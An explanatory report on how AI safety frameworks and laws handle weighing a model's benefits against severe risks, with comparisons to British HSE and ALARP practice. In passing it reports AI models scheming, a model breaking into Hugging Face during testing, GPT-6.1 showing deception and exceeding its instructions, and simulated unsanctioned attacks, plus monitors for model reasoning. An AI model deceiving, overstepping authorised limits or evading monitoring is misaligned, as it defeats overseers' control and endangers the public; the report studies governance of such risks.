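# Making benefit weighing in AI safety frameworks explicit and auditable

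## What would it mean for a benefit judgement to be checkable?

An AI safety framework is a developer's policy for assessing severe risks from its most capable AI models and deciding whether to develop or release them. These risks include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and an AI system escaping human control. Several developers also consider a model's expected benefits when deciding whether to accept its risks, which this report calls benefit weighing. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that many developers seemed to consider both harms and benefits to society, but did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

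Four practices could make a benefit judgement easier for outsiders to check: numerical limits on risk, written explanations of why benefits justify risks, review by independent organisations, and public ratings of the frameworks. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft, industrial sites and medicines have faced the same problem for decades, so their methods offer a comparison.

### One release, described twice

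A hypothetical developer has built a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Software owners can use it to repair their systems, and criminals to break into them. The developer releases the model and announces, "We judged that the benefits outweigh the risks."

An outsider can confirm that the developer made this statement and released the model, but very little else. The statement leaves out which harms the developer considered, how likely it thought them, what it counted as a benefit, and what finding would have led it to hold the model back. If a serious attack follows, the developer can reply that it had expected some attacks and still thought the release worthwhile, and no record exists that could contradict this reply.

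Now suppose the developer had published a rule six months earlier. Under the rule, it will not release a model if there is more than a 1% probability that, within a year, someone uses the model for a cyberattack costing about $1 billion. Below that limit, it will release the model only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. In its file on this model, the developer estimates the probability at 2% without safeguards and 0.5% with them, and names the tests and expert estimates behind both figures. It also estimates that software owners will avoid $40 million a year in damage by repairing flaws sooner. A named security laboratory has read the unpublished test results and stated publicly that it would put the probability with safeguards closer to 0.8%.

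An outsider can check the date of the rule and compare 0.5% with 1%. They can also multiply 0.5% by $1 billion, which gives an expected harm of $5 million against a benefit of $40 million. With the laboratory's figure, the expected harm is $8 million and the release still passes. They can ask where the $40 million came from. They may also think the 1% limit is far too high, and they can now dispute that rule openly.

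### Where safety frameworks came from

The idea dates from September 2023, when METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described a policy in which a developer states what level of AI capability its current protections can handle and under what conditions it would stop. METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests models for dangerous abilities, wanted such a policy to cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, published the first one that month, with METR's advice. Its "AI Safety Levels" were based loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each level paired a capability threshold, meaning a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards, with those safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its safeguards fell behind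 its models' abilities.

METR already anticipated one kind of weighing, in which a careful developer believes that stopping would only leave AI development to careless rivals. METR accepted that such a developer might continue in some scenarios, provided that it told its employees, board and state authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its scaling was no longer safe.

In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. The text of their commitments, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. A company may develop or deploy a model only if the risk left after safeguards stays below those thresholds. This rule does not weigh benefits. The text balances harm against benefit only for disclosure, where a company may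 withhold information if publishing it would do harm out of proportion to the benefit to society.

Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

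A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but the probability of harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what resources they have, and how ready society is. Koessler and colleagues still recommend that developers rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because developers can test abilities more reliably than they can estimate risk. But they would have developers first choose a limit on risk, trace the routes from model to harm, and then set the capability threshold where the estimated risk would pass the limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how safeguards become harder to justify and calibrate without this work, because they are not tied to a concrete scenario of harm. Weighing benefits also requires this work, because a developer needs some estimate of harm to compare them with.

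### Four terms and one set of numbers

A risk tolerance, which Koessler and colleagues call a risk threshold, is the most risk a decision maker will accept, ideally stated as the probability of a harm of a given size over a given period. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the invented case, the tolerance is 1% a year for an attack costing about $1 billion. The period matters because a risk of 1% a year adds up to nearly 10% over ten years, and because a one-year window would miss a weapons project that takes three years.

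Residual risk is what remains after safeguards are in place, here 0.5%. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the example of a nuclear plant, where some chance of a radiological spill always remains and regulators, users and developers have to decide how much to tolerate. Its AI example is a training method that OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research presented as cutting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. The remaining scheming may be residual risk that the developer accepts. But that figure measures how often a model misbehaves, so someone would still have to work out how often the misbehaviour leads to harm.

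Absolute risk is the full risk a model poses, whatever other developers do. Marginal risk is what the model adds to the risk that already exists because of other models and tools. Suppose the yearly probability of a $1 billion attack from any source is 3.0% without the release and 3.1% with it, because most of the criminals who would use the new model would otherwise have succeeded with a rival's. The absolute risk after safeguards is still 0.5%, but the marginal risk is only 0.1 percentage points. A developer with a tolerance of 0.2% would have to withhold the model if the tolerance applied to absolute risk, but could release it if the tolerance applied to marginal risk.

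The marginal figure also depends on the baseline. If the release is compared with search engines, textbooks and ordinary hacking tools, but not with other AI models, it might add 0.4 points. Anthropic's original policy used roughly this baseline. It excluded other companies' language models, reasoning that a rival's catastrophic risk does not make one's own acceptable. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does allow arguments from marginal risk, under extra conditions.

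Koessler and colleagues think marginal risk is usually the better measure where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cybercrime, rather than creating a new one. They also warn that if developers may include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each can behave recklessly because it assumes the others will. Risk can also build up gradually even when developers act in good faith. If ten releases in a row each added 0.1 percentage points to the risk left by the previous one, the total would rise from 3.0% to 4.0%, yet every release would pass a marginal tolerance of 0.2 points. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) likewise warns that comparison with earlier AI systems can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

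### Three decision rules

Developers and regulators can combine these quantities in different ways, and much confusion about benefit weighing comes from running the ways together.

Under a fixed risk limit, the developer releases the model only if its risk is within the limit, and benefits play no part in that decision. Benefits may have influenced the limit itself, since whoever sets it can make it looser for an activity that society values highly. The Seoul commitments have this form, as did Anthropic's policy until recently. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company to safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels".

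Under a balance, the developer releases the model if the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms, and no level of risk is too high in itself. Google promised in 2018 that where there was a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues describe this as a risk threshold, "albeit a very vague one".

A rule can combine a limit on risk with a weighing of benefits against harms. If a model's risk is above the limit, no benefit can make the model acceptable. Below the limit, the benefits must still outweigh the harms. Many safety regulators use a similar rule with two limits, and require operators to reduce any risk that falls between them as far as is reasonably practicable.

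The rules give different answers for the same model. In the table, the limit is 1%, the attack costs $1 billion, and the middle column shows the model with its safeguards removed.

| Rule | Risk 0.5%, benefit $40m | Risk 2%, benefit $40m | Risk 0.5%, benefit $2m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Release | Withhold | Release |
| Balance | Release | Release | Withhold |
| Limit with balancing below it | Release | Withhold | Withhold |

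Weighing expected harm against benefit would allow the model even without safeguards, because the expected harm of $20 million is less than the $40 million benefit. The fixed limit would allow a model whose expected harm is more than twice its benefit.

An outsider can test a fixed limit with the tolerance and the risk estimate, but testing a balance also requires the benefit estimate and a rate of exchange between risk and benefit. Stating both sides in dollars makes that rate look easier to set than it is. A developer that weighs faster medical research against a chance of mass deaths has to find a common unit or explain how it managed without one. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty. However, a fixed limit can be just as hard to check. "Below acceptable levels" is a fixed limit, but without a number or a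 test for "acceptable", an outsider can check it no better than Google's balance.

### Five checks

This reference uses its own set of five questions, listed below, to assess every practice it examines. No regulator or standards body prescribes them as a set, though each has some basis in the literature on risk.

1. Was the rule fixed before the decision? Companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk was acceptable, and Koessler and colleagues favour limits set in advance for that reason. If the rule concerns marginal risk, the baseline is part of the rule and the developer has to fix it at the same time.

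2. Are the inputs recorded with their sources? This applies to benefits as much as to risks. A bare "0.5%" fails. It passes if the record shows which tests, incident data or expert judgements produced the figure and how uncertain they are.

3. Can an outsider rework the conclusion? The Seoul text asks for something close to this: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Reworking does not require agreement. Someone who thinks the software model will save $4 million, and not $40 million, should be able to put in that figure and find that the decision changes.

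4. May an independent party see the evidence and disagree in public? Developers cannot safely publish everything, since a detailed test of attack skills may itself help attackers, so somebody outside the company needs private access. Independence is hard to secure. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results.

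5. Does anything follow when a check fails? Withholding the model is the plainest consequence. Koessler and colleagues list milder ones, such as a duty to notify the board or a regulator, who might hold a veto, or a further round of tests with outside evaluators. If a developer can exceed its own limit, note the fact and release anyway, the other four checks produce paperwork.

### Auditable and still wrong

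Even if the file on the software model passes all five checks, the true risk could be 5%, ten times the estimate. There have been few incidents to learn from, so the estimate rests largely on modelling and expert judgement, and it leaves out any route to harm that nobody imagined. The outside laboratory read the same file and may have missed the same route.

Errors can also be deliberate. A fixed limit prevents a company from redefining "acceptable" afterwards, which makes it more tempting to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can exploit the uncertainty and subjectivity of risk estimation to get the results they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility". As one remedy, they suggest having separate assessors estimate how much a model helps with each stage of a biological attack, from the idea through acquiring the agent to its release, so that none of them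 has to estimate the overall risk. A single score can also mislead honest readers because it hides the range of opinion behind it. A careful team with no written record may well make a better decision than a careless team with a complete one.

The record makes it possible to find a mistake in the judgement. The file's risk estimate was based on the assumption that safeguards would stop three quarters of the risk, reducing it from 2% to 0.5%. If monitoring after release shows that they stop only a quarter, the risk is 1.5%. Anyone with the file can then see which figure was wrong and that the model is over the developer's own limit.

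## Where do benefits enter current company frameworks and laws?

OpenAI, Google and Meta all justify building advanced AI by its benefits, yet their safety frameworks mostly leave benefits out of the written test for releasing a model. Companies consider benefits earlier, when they plan a model or decide how much security is worth the cost, but they don't have to estimate how large those benefits are. Google makes one exception, a clause that lets it publish a model's weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. European and American laws now require developers to describe how they judge severe risks, but do not settle whether developers may count benefits in that judgment.

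### Benefits at the planning stage

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) discusses benefits only in its preamble. There, OpenAI describes highly capable systems that "create significant benefits and also bring new risks" and pairs each danger it tracks with a related benefit. For example, biological skills that could help someone build a weapon could also lead to cures. When a model reaches one of the framework's capability thresholds, a panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The panel considers the model's abilities, the ways harm could come about, the strength of the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already create.

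This is written as a fixed limit, but OpenAI doesn't say how to measure "sufficiently". Panel members who believe a model will speed up medical research could accept somewhat weaker safeguards, perhaps without noticing, and the record would contain only a judgement about safeguards. OpenAI also asks the panel to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. So the downsides of caution carry some weight, but nobody has to record how much.

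Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of a policy from February 2025, the company outlines each new model's "intended uses and anticipated benefits", expected abilities, planned form of release and computing requirements. It uses this outline to choose comparable models, then tracks the new model against them during development. No later step requires anyone to revisit the benefits. Reviewers deciding on release look at residual risk, and Meta may release a model rated "high" only if mitigations bring it down to "moderate or lower". A model at that level could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has listed.

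Meta comes closest to a real comparison in cybersecurity. If a model passes Meta's threshold for skills that serve both attack and defence, Meta promises to "rigorously study" how much the model would help each side, given the money, skill and motives of actual attackers and defenders. It will also consider giving access to defenders first, such as large software providers and widely used open-source projects. The invented model in the previous section, which finds flaws in software, would need this study. However, Meta doesn't say what result would change its decision or what unit it would use to compare the two sides.

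Meta's 2025 version made the case for benefits more directly, arguing that keeping them in view would steer the company towards mitigations that did not destroy them. It was also blunter about what should happen at each level of risk. Its heading for critical models was "Stop development" and its heading for high-risk models was "Do not release", which are now "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". The tone changed more than the substance, since both versions let a model proceed once mitigations have reduced its risk enough. But readers can no longer tell from the headings what happens by default, and have to trust the assessment of the mitigations.

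### Google's two ways of counting benefits

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0 of a policy from its DeepMind laboratory, is based on capability thresholds that Google calls Critical Capability Levels. Google treats the risk from a model below all of them as acceptable. A model that reaches one needs measures against misuse of the released product and security against theft of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's permission.

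Benefits influence how much security Google recommends at each threshold. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, it recommends level 2 on a scale based on one from the research organisation RAND. Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want to steal such a model, but it expects automated defences and social adaptation to reduce the damage. It therefore considers higher security and "the resulting costs to innovation" to be "likely not warranted". For a model that could do the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost, it recommends level 4 despite "substantial innovation costs".

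This is legitimate, and Google sets its recommendations before a model reaches the threshold, as the first of the five checks requires. Google also publishes its reasons, so outsiders can challenge them, but only to a limited extent, because it estimates neither the harm to innovation nor the probability and harm of a theft. For example, someone who thinks level 3 would burden Google very little has no figure to dispute.

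Second, benefits can enter when a company decides whether to accept a risk. Google accepts the risk of a model that has reached a threshold if, for example, the model's security meets the recommended level or matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if Google assesses that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". The framework needs a clause like this last one because protecting weights from theft makes no sense once the company has published them. But Google notes that releasing weights may let others remove a model's safeguards. This clause is the only place where the framework explicitly weighs benefits against risks, and it applies to a decision the company cannot reverse once others have copied the weights.

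As worded, the clause also sets no level of risk above which benefits stop counting, and it gives no method for estimating them. Google repeats the clause for models that speed up or automate AI research, including at the level where it recommends its strongest security and warns of catastrophe if hostile actors obtained the model. Google has kept the weights of its strongest Gemini models private, so the clause may never have been decisive at these thresholds, but it would matter a great deal if Google released those weights.

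The ordinary route to release is hard to check for a different reason. Google requires measures against misuse to bring the risk to "an appropriate level proportionate to the risk", but its considerations for judging this include whether the measures have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, which is close to circular. Google also acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective and describes the aim as "balancing safety with innovation". An outsider could not tell from this whether Google limits the risk, weighs it against benefits, or does different things in different cases.

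For misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, Google describes two levels of reasoning ability at which a model might be able to undermine human control. It calls both levels exploratory and states that it sets no explicit acceptance criteria for them. For the lower level it suggests an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, and for the higher level it says only that research is under way. Leaving out criteria may be honest, given how little anyone knows about measuring the danger, but a model that deceives its users could pass through version 3.0 without having to satisfy any rule about deception.

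### Numbers that limit behaviour

xAI, which develops the Grok models, is one of two companies that have published numerical criteria. It stated in its August 2025 framework that a deployed model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also set a limit of 1 in 2 on the rate of dishonest answers in MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Neither criterion includes benefits.

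Meta gives a comparable figure as an illustration. It would accept a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of requests that could support work on biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time when the requests include typical tricks for getting around safeguards. For cybersecurity, Meta provisionally rates a model as high risk if it solves at least 75% of the simple hacking exercises in any category, counting an exercise as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. It then holds back deployment until it has run harder tests.

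These rules are better than "acceptable levels" in one respect, because anyone with the same test and access to the model can repeat the measurement. But like the scheming rates in the previous section, they measure behaviour, not harm. A 40% rate of safe answers under attack means that up to 60% of attempts succeed. If attempts were independent, someone who tried three times would have up to about a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³) of getting at least one harmful answer. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many people try, how much the answers help them, and whether the company notices and bans them first. Neither Meta nor xAI connects its figures to a probability of attack, so neither could use them to compare harm with benefit.

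### Who decides, and what must they publish?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders may decide without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves a release. Google assigns the review to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify. At all three companies, the people who weigh the risk work for the business that gains from the release.

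The duty to publish is stronger than the duty to weigh benefits. OpenAI commits to releasing its capability results for major deployments and "our reasoning for the deployment decision", with redactions where necessary. On a plain reading, OpenAI would have to disclose when expected benefits had decided the outcome. Meta promises a preparedness report with each closed or open release, including its rationale for each type of risk and enough evidence to justify its rating of the residual risk. It also promises to explain any redactions as far as it safely can.

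Google promises much less in its framework. If a model reaches a threshold and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims to share" relevant information with governments, and it may consider telling other organisations. In practice Google publishes model cards and safety reports, but version 3.0 of the framework would allow it to release a model's weights based on a judgement about benefits without publishing that judgement.

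### The release that OpenAI called off

Two OpenAI decisions from the late summer of 2026 show how much of a company's standard outsiders can see when the company has to apply it. In the first, the standard was public. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model meets if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. At that level, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

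In August, OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, appeared to be close. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had paused about two weeks of training intended for deployment and put its largest training run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the early evidence about Astra and a separate incident in which, as Constantin described it, an unreleased model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had underestimated that model and so had not been monitoring it. The company now required monitoring for its most capable training runs, which took about 20% extra computing. It also announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework.

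On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, the first to do so, and needed stronger safeguards. Outsiders could follow part of this decision. The threshold was more than a year old, OpenAI admitted that its model had crossed it, and development slowed. The public therefore knew in advance when OpenAI would have to stop, but didn't know what would allow it to start again, because the framework had never defined the safeguards a Critical model would need. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

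The second decision came four weeks later, when OpenAI cancelled the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported on 28 September in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to exceed its instructions without checking back. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one about staying within authorised limits and one about reporting its own actions.

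OpenAI's framework comes closest to setting a threshold for acceptable deception in an appendix of illustrative safeguards. The appendix suggests that a developer could argue that a model is safe because it has shown "sufficiently minimal indications of misaligned behaviors like deception or scheming". No published number defines "sufficiently minimal". The reports are consistent with a rule that each model must behave at least as well as the last one, a fixed maximum rate of deception, or a general judgement that took both test results into account. These rules would lead to different decisions about the next model. Under the first, OpenAI could release a model slightly less deceptive than its predecessor, however deceptive the predecessor was.

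On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, cited these findings and argued that OpenAI had probably decided correctly but should not have been the one to decide. OpenAI planned to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same underlying model while it worked on the failings, and Jackson wrote that outsiders had to take its word that it would do so safely. Outsiders could infer at most that OpenAI's bar for release lay somewhere between a model it had released and one it had not, assuming the bar had not moved.

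They also could not tell whether benefits had counted. OpenAI gave up a launch just before its developer conference, so the decision was a sacrifice. But a company with a fixed limit on deception would have made the same choice as one that weighed the model's usefulness against the danger and found the danger greater. The cancellation clearly passes only the last of the five checks, since failing the standard had a real consequence. That still matters, because many rules that look better as written have never stopped a product.

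OpenAI has since moved towards more documentation. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated the same day as the cancellation, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI treats that as a distant aim. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* placed alignment testing at the internal-use stage, before public release. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* had introduced four outside assessors, which could in time let someone other than OpenAI confirm how strict its safety standard is.

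### What the law requires

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The Preparedness Framework's financial threshold is at least a hundred times higher. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model if its residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels". It will also document its justification for accepting the risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

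#### The European Union

That last duty comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the binding AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

Measure 4.1 of the safety chapter requires a developer to describe and justify how it will decide whether systemic risks, the Code's term for the most serious ones, are acceptable. For each risk, the developer must define measurable tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The tiers may also include estimates of risk. The developer must then explain how it uses the tiers, justify why this keeps each risk and the overall risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. Under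 Measure 4.2, it may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

So a signatory must state a limit, but it can define that limit by capability without giving a probability of harm. Measure 4.1 neither invites developers to cite benefits nor forbids it. A company could hardly argue under Measure 4.2 that an unacceptable risk was worth taking. But when drawing its tiers, it could argue that a valuable technology justifies a higher level of acceptable risk, and the Commission would then have to decide whether that counts as a justification.

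Developers give their reasons for accepting a model's risks mainly to the regulator. They send the Commission's AI Office their framework and a report on each model that includes these reasons, and they publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluation, except when a model is similar to one already judged safe or no qualified evaluator is available. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

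This arrangement makes the gap in Google's public framework look odd. Under the Code, every signatory must assess four risks, including loss of control, and set tiers for each. Google must therefore give the AI Office acceptance criteria for a risk that version 3.0 treats as illustrative. If Google has written these criteria, the AI Office can check more than the public can.

#### California and other states

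California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities and how they review risk assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model. For each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how involved outside evaluators were. SB 53 does not require developers to state how much risk they will accept or why a particular risk was worth taking. It also does not address benefits, so companies may cite them or leave them out.

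The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and violations include a company's failure to follow its own published framework. A voluntary promise therefore gains legal force once a company writes it into the framework. This also rewards vague writing. A company that promised to keep the annual risk of a billion-dollar attack below 1% could be sued over its estimate, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise of "appropriate" mitigation.

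OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53, so the law's penalty for a company that breaks its own rules probably applies to that document and not to the Preparedness Framework, where OpenAI describes practices that go beyond the law. SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover some claims made elsewhere. The governance document's rules for loss of control are mostly exploratory, and its tiers describe a model's ability to deceive and evade monitoring, so an outsider could not have used them to determine how much actual deception was too much for GPT-6.1.

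*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, because they hold most of the expertise, and gives public bodies the means to verify their claims. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks must be. Asking for the reasoning behind each threshold, as well as the threshold itself, could reveal companies' judgements about benefits without telling them what to conclude.

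The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". In negligence law, courts often judge what is reasonable by comparing a danger with the burden of avoiding it, including any benefits lost, so the ban would probably have forced developers to defend their benefit estimates before a judge. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's SB 53. The amended act, which applies from January 2027, relies on published frameworks and rapid incident reporting, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, it requires neither a numerical limit nor an account of benefits. Illinois has adopted a similar approach, according to the Carnegie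 report.

#### Federal proposals

The United States has no federal equivalent of these laws. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit their most advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A company that deployed a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill would give the government access to the evidence, but it would not require companies to state a limit or publish their reasons, and it gives benefits no defined role.

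In December 2025, however, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national standard that would override them. If Congress passed such a standard without disclosure duties, the standard would override the only domestic law that can penalise American developers for ignoring a published framework.

The table applies the five checks to release decisions in which benefits might be a factor. For the laws, it shows what they require of a developer, or would require in the case of the federal bill.

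| Actor | Rule fixed beforehand? | Inputs recorded? | Can outsiders rework it? | Independent public dissent? | Consequence of failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability thresholds, but no measure of "sufficiently" | Risks, not benefits | No | Assessors began work in November 2026 | Company withholds the model, as with GPT-6.1 |
| Google | Capability thresholds, except for misalignment | Reasons for security levels, without estimates | No | No guaranteed right | Company withholds the model |
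| Meta | Yes, with some test scores | Risks; benefits only at planning | Some test results | No guaranteed right | Company withholds the model |
| xAI | Yes, as rates of behaviour | Test scores, not benefits | Some test results | No guaranteed right | Company's own decision |
| EU Code | Measurable tiers | Risks, in a report to the regulator | Mainly the regulator | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Fines under the AI Act |
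| SB 53 | Capability thresholds | Published summaries of risks | No | Not required | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Published framework | Risks, not benefits | No | Not required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Federal bill | No limit required | Evidence goes to the government | Government only | Government testing | At least $1 million a day |

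## How do nuclear, aviation and industrial regulators accept a risk?

AI developers mostly decide for themselves what counts as an acceptable risk. For power stations, chemical plants and airliners, regulators have had to define it, often with numbers. The benefits of electricity or air travel influence how much risk these regulators tolerate from an industry as a whole. But the operator of a particular plant usually can't win approval for extra risk by showing that its product is valuable. Its discussions with the regulator are about narrower questions, such as whether one more safety measure would be worth the cost.

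### Britain's three bands of risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, published its method in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The document divides risks into three bands and gives guideline figures for the risk of death.

| Band | Yearly risk of death to one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop |
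| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000 | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Usually nothing further, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) rules out an activity in the highest risk band whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. It also allows brief periods of high risk, such as when emergency crews are saving lives. In the middle band, people tolerate a risk for benefits such as jobs, cheaper goods or a reliable power supply. In return, HSE expects the operator to assess the risk properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and review it as knowledge and techniques improve.

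HSE chose this mixture because it found problems with each simpler rule. Comparing costs and benefits alone sets no upper bound on risk. A risk limit alone tends to push assessors towards unrealistic worst cases, and meeting it can cost far more than the safety gained is worth. A rule that everyone must use state-of-the-art protection would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

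The upper limits rarely determine whether a risk is accepted, because HSE derived them for the activities that are hardest to control and most British industries do much better. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, a rate roughly a twentieth of the limit. HSE also describes its figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry often uses these figures wrongly.

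Public concern can override the figures too. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, a risk within the broadly acceptable band. HSE still took firm enforcement action, partly because some landlords were endangering their tenants to avoid the cost of simple safety checks. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing adventure centres, although the historical risk of death was low. So an outsider who knows the risk estimate and the bands can't always predict what HSE will do.

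### Working through an ALARP decision

British courts defined the ALARP duty, notably in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949. An operator may reject a practicable safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A measure that costs somewhat more than its safety benefit is worth is therefore still compulsory.

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 people. For £1 million, the operator could install a system that halves this chance for 20 years. Without the system, the expected number of deaths is 50 ÷ 10,000 = 0.005 a year. The system would avert half of these, or 0.0025 a year, which adds up to 0.05 over 20 years.

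In 2001, HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million. This example uses £2 million, a round figure that allows for inflation and income growth since then. At that value, the averted deaths are worth £0.1 million, so the system costs ten times its benefit.

An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the system immediately. Under ALARP, the operator also has to show that ten to one is a gross disproportion. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views held by a pipeline operators' association, expresses the test as a formula. The operator may leave a measure out if

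cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor.

HSE has no fixed method for choosing the factor, but its guidance, updated in 2023, gives rules of thumb that go back to the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The factor is up to 3 for risks to workers, and for risks to the public it is 2 if the risk is low and 10 if the risk is high.

If the 50 people are workers, a ratio of 10 is well above 3 and the operator can probably decline. If they are neighbours who are nearly always at home, each faces a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000, which is HSE's limit for the public. A factor of 10 seems right in that case, and the ratio equals it but doesn't exceed it, so the operator would have to install the system.

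Small changes in the assumptions can reverse this result. HSE discounts future safety benefits by about 1.5% a year, so 20 years of benefits count as about 17. This raises the ratio to nearly 12, and the operator no longer has to install the system. But HSE also expects the operator to subtract its own savings from the cost. If the system would prevent £200,000 of damage and lost production, the ratio falls to about 9 and the operator has to install it after all. If the accident is also twice as likely as the operator estimated, the ratio halves. HSE therefore wants operators to vary their assumptions and show the results, particularly when they use the analysis to argue against a measure.

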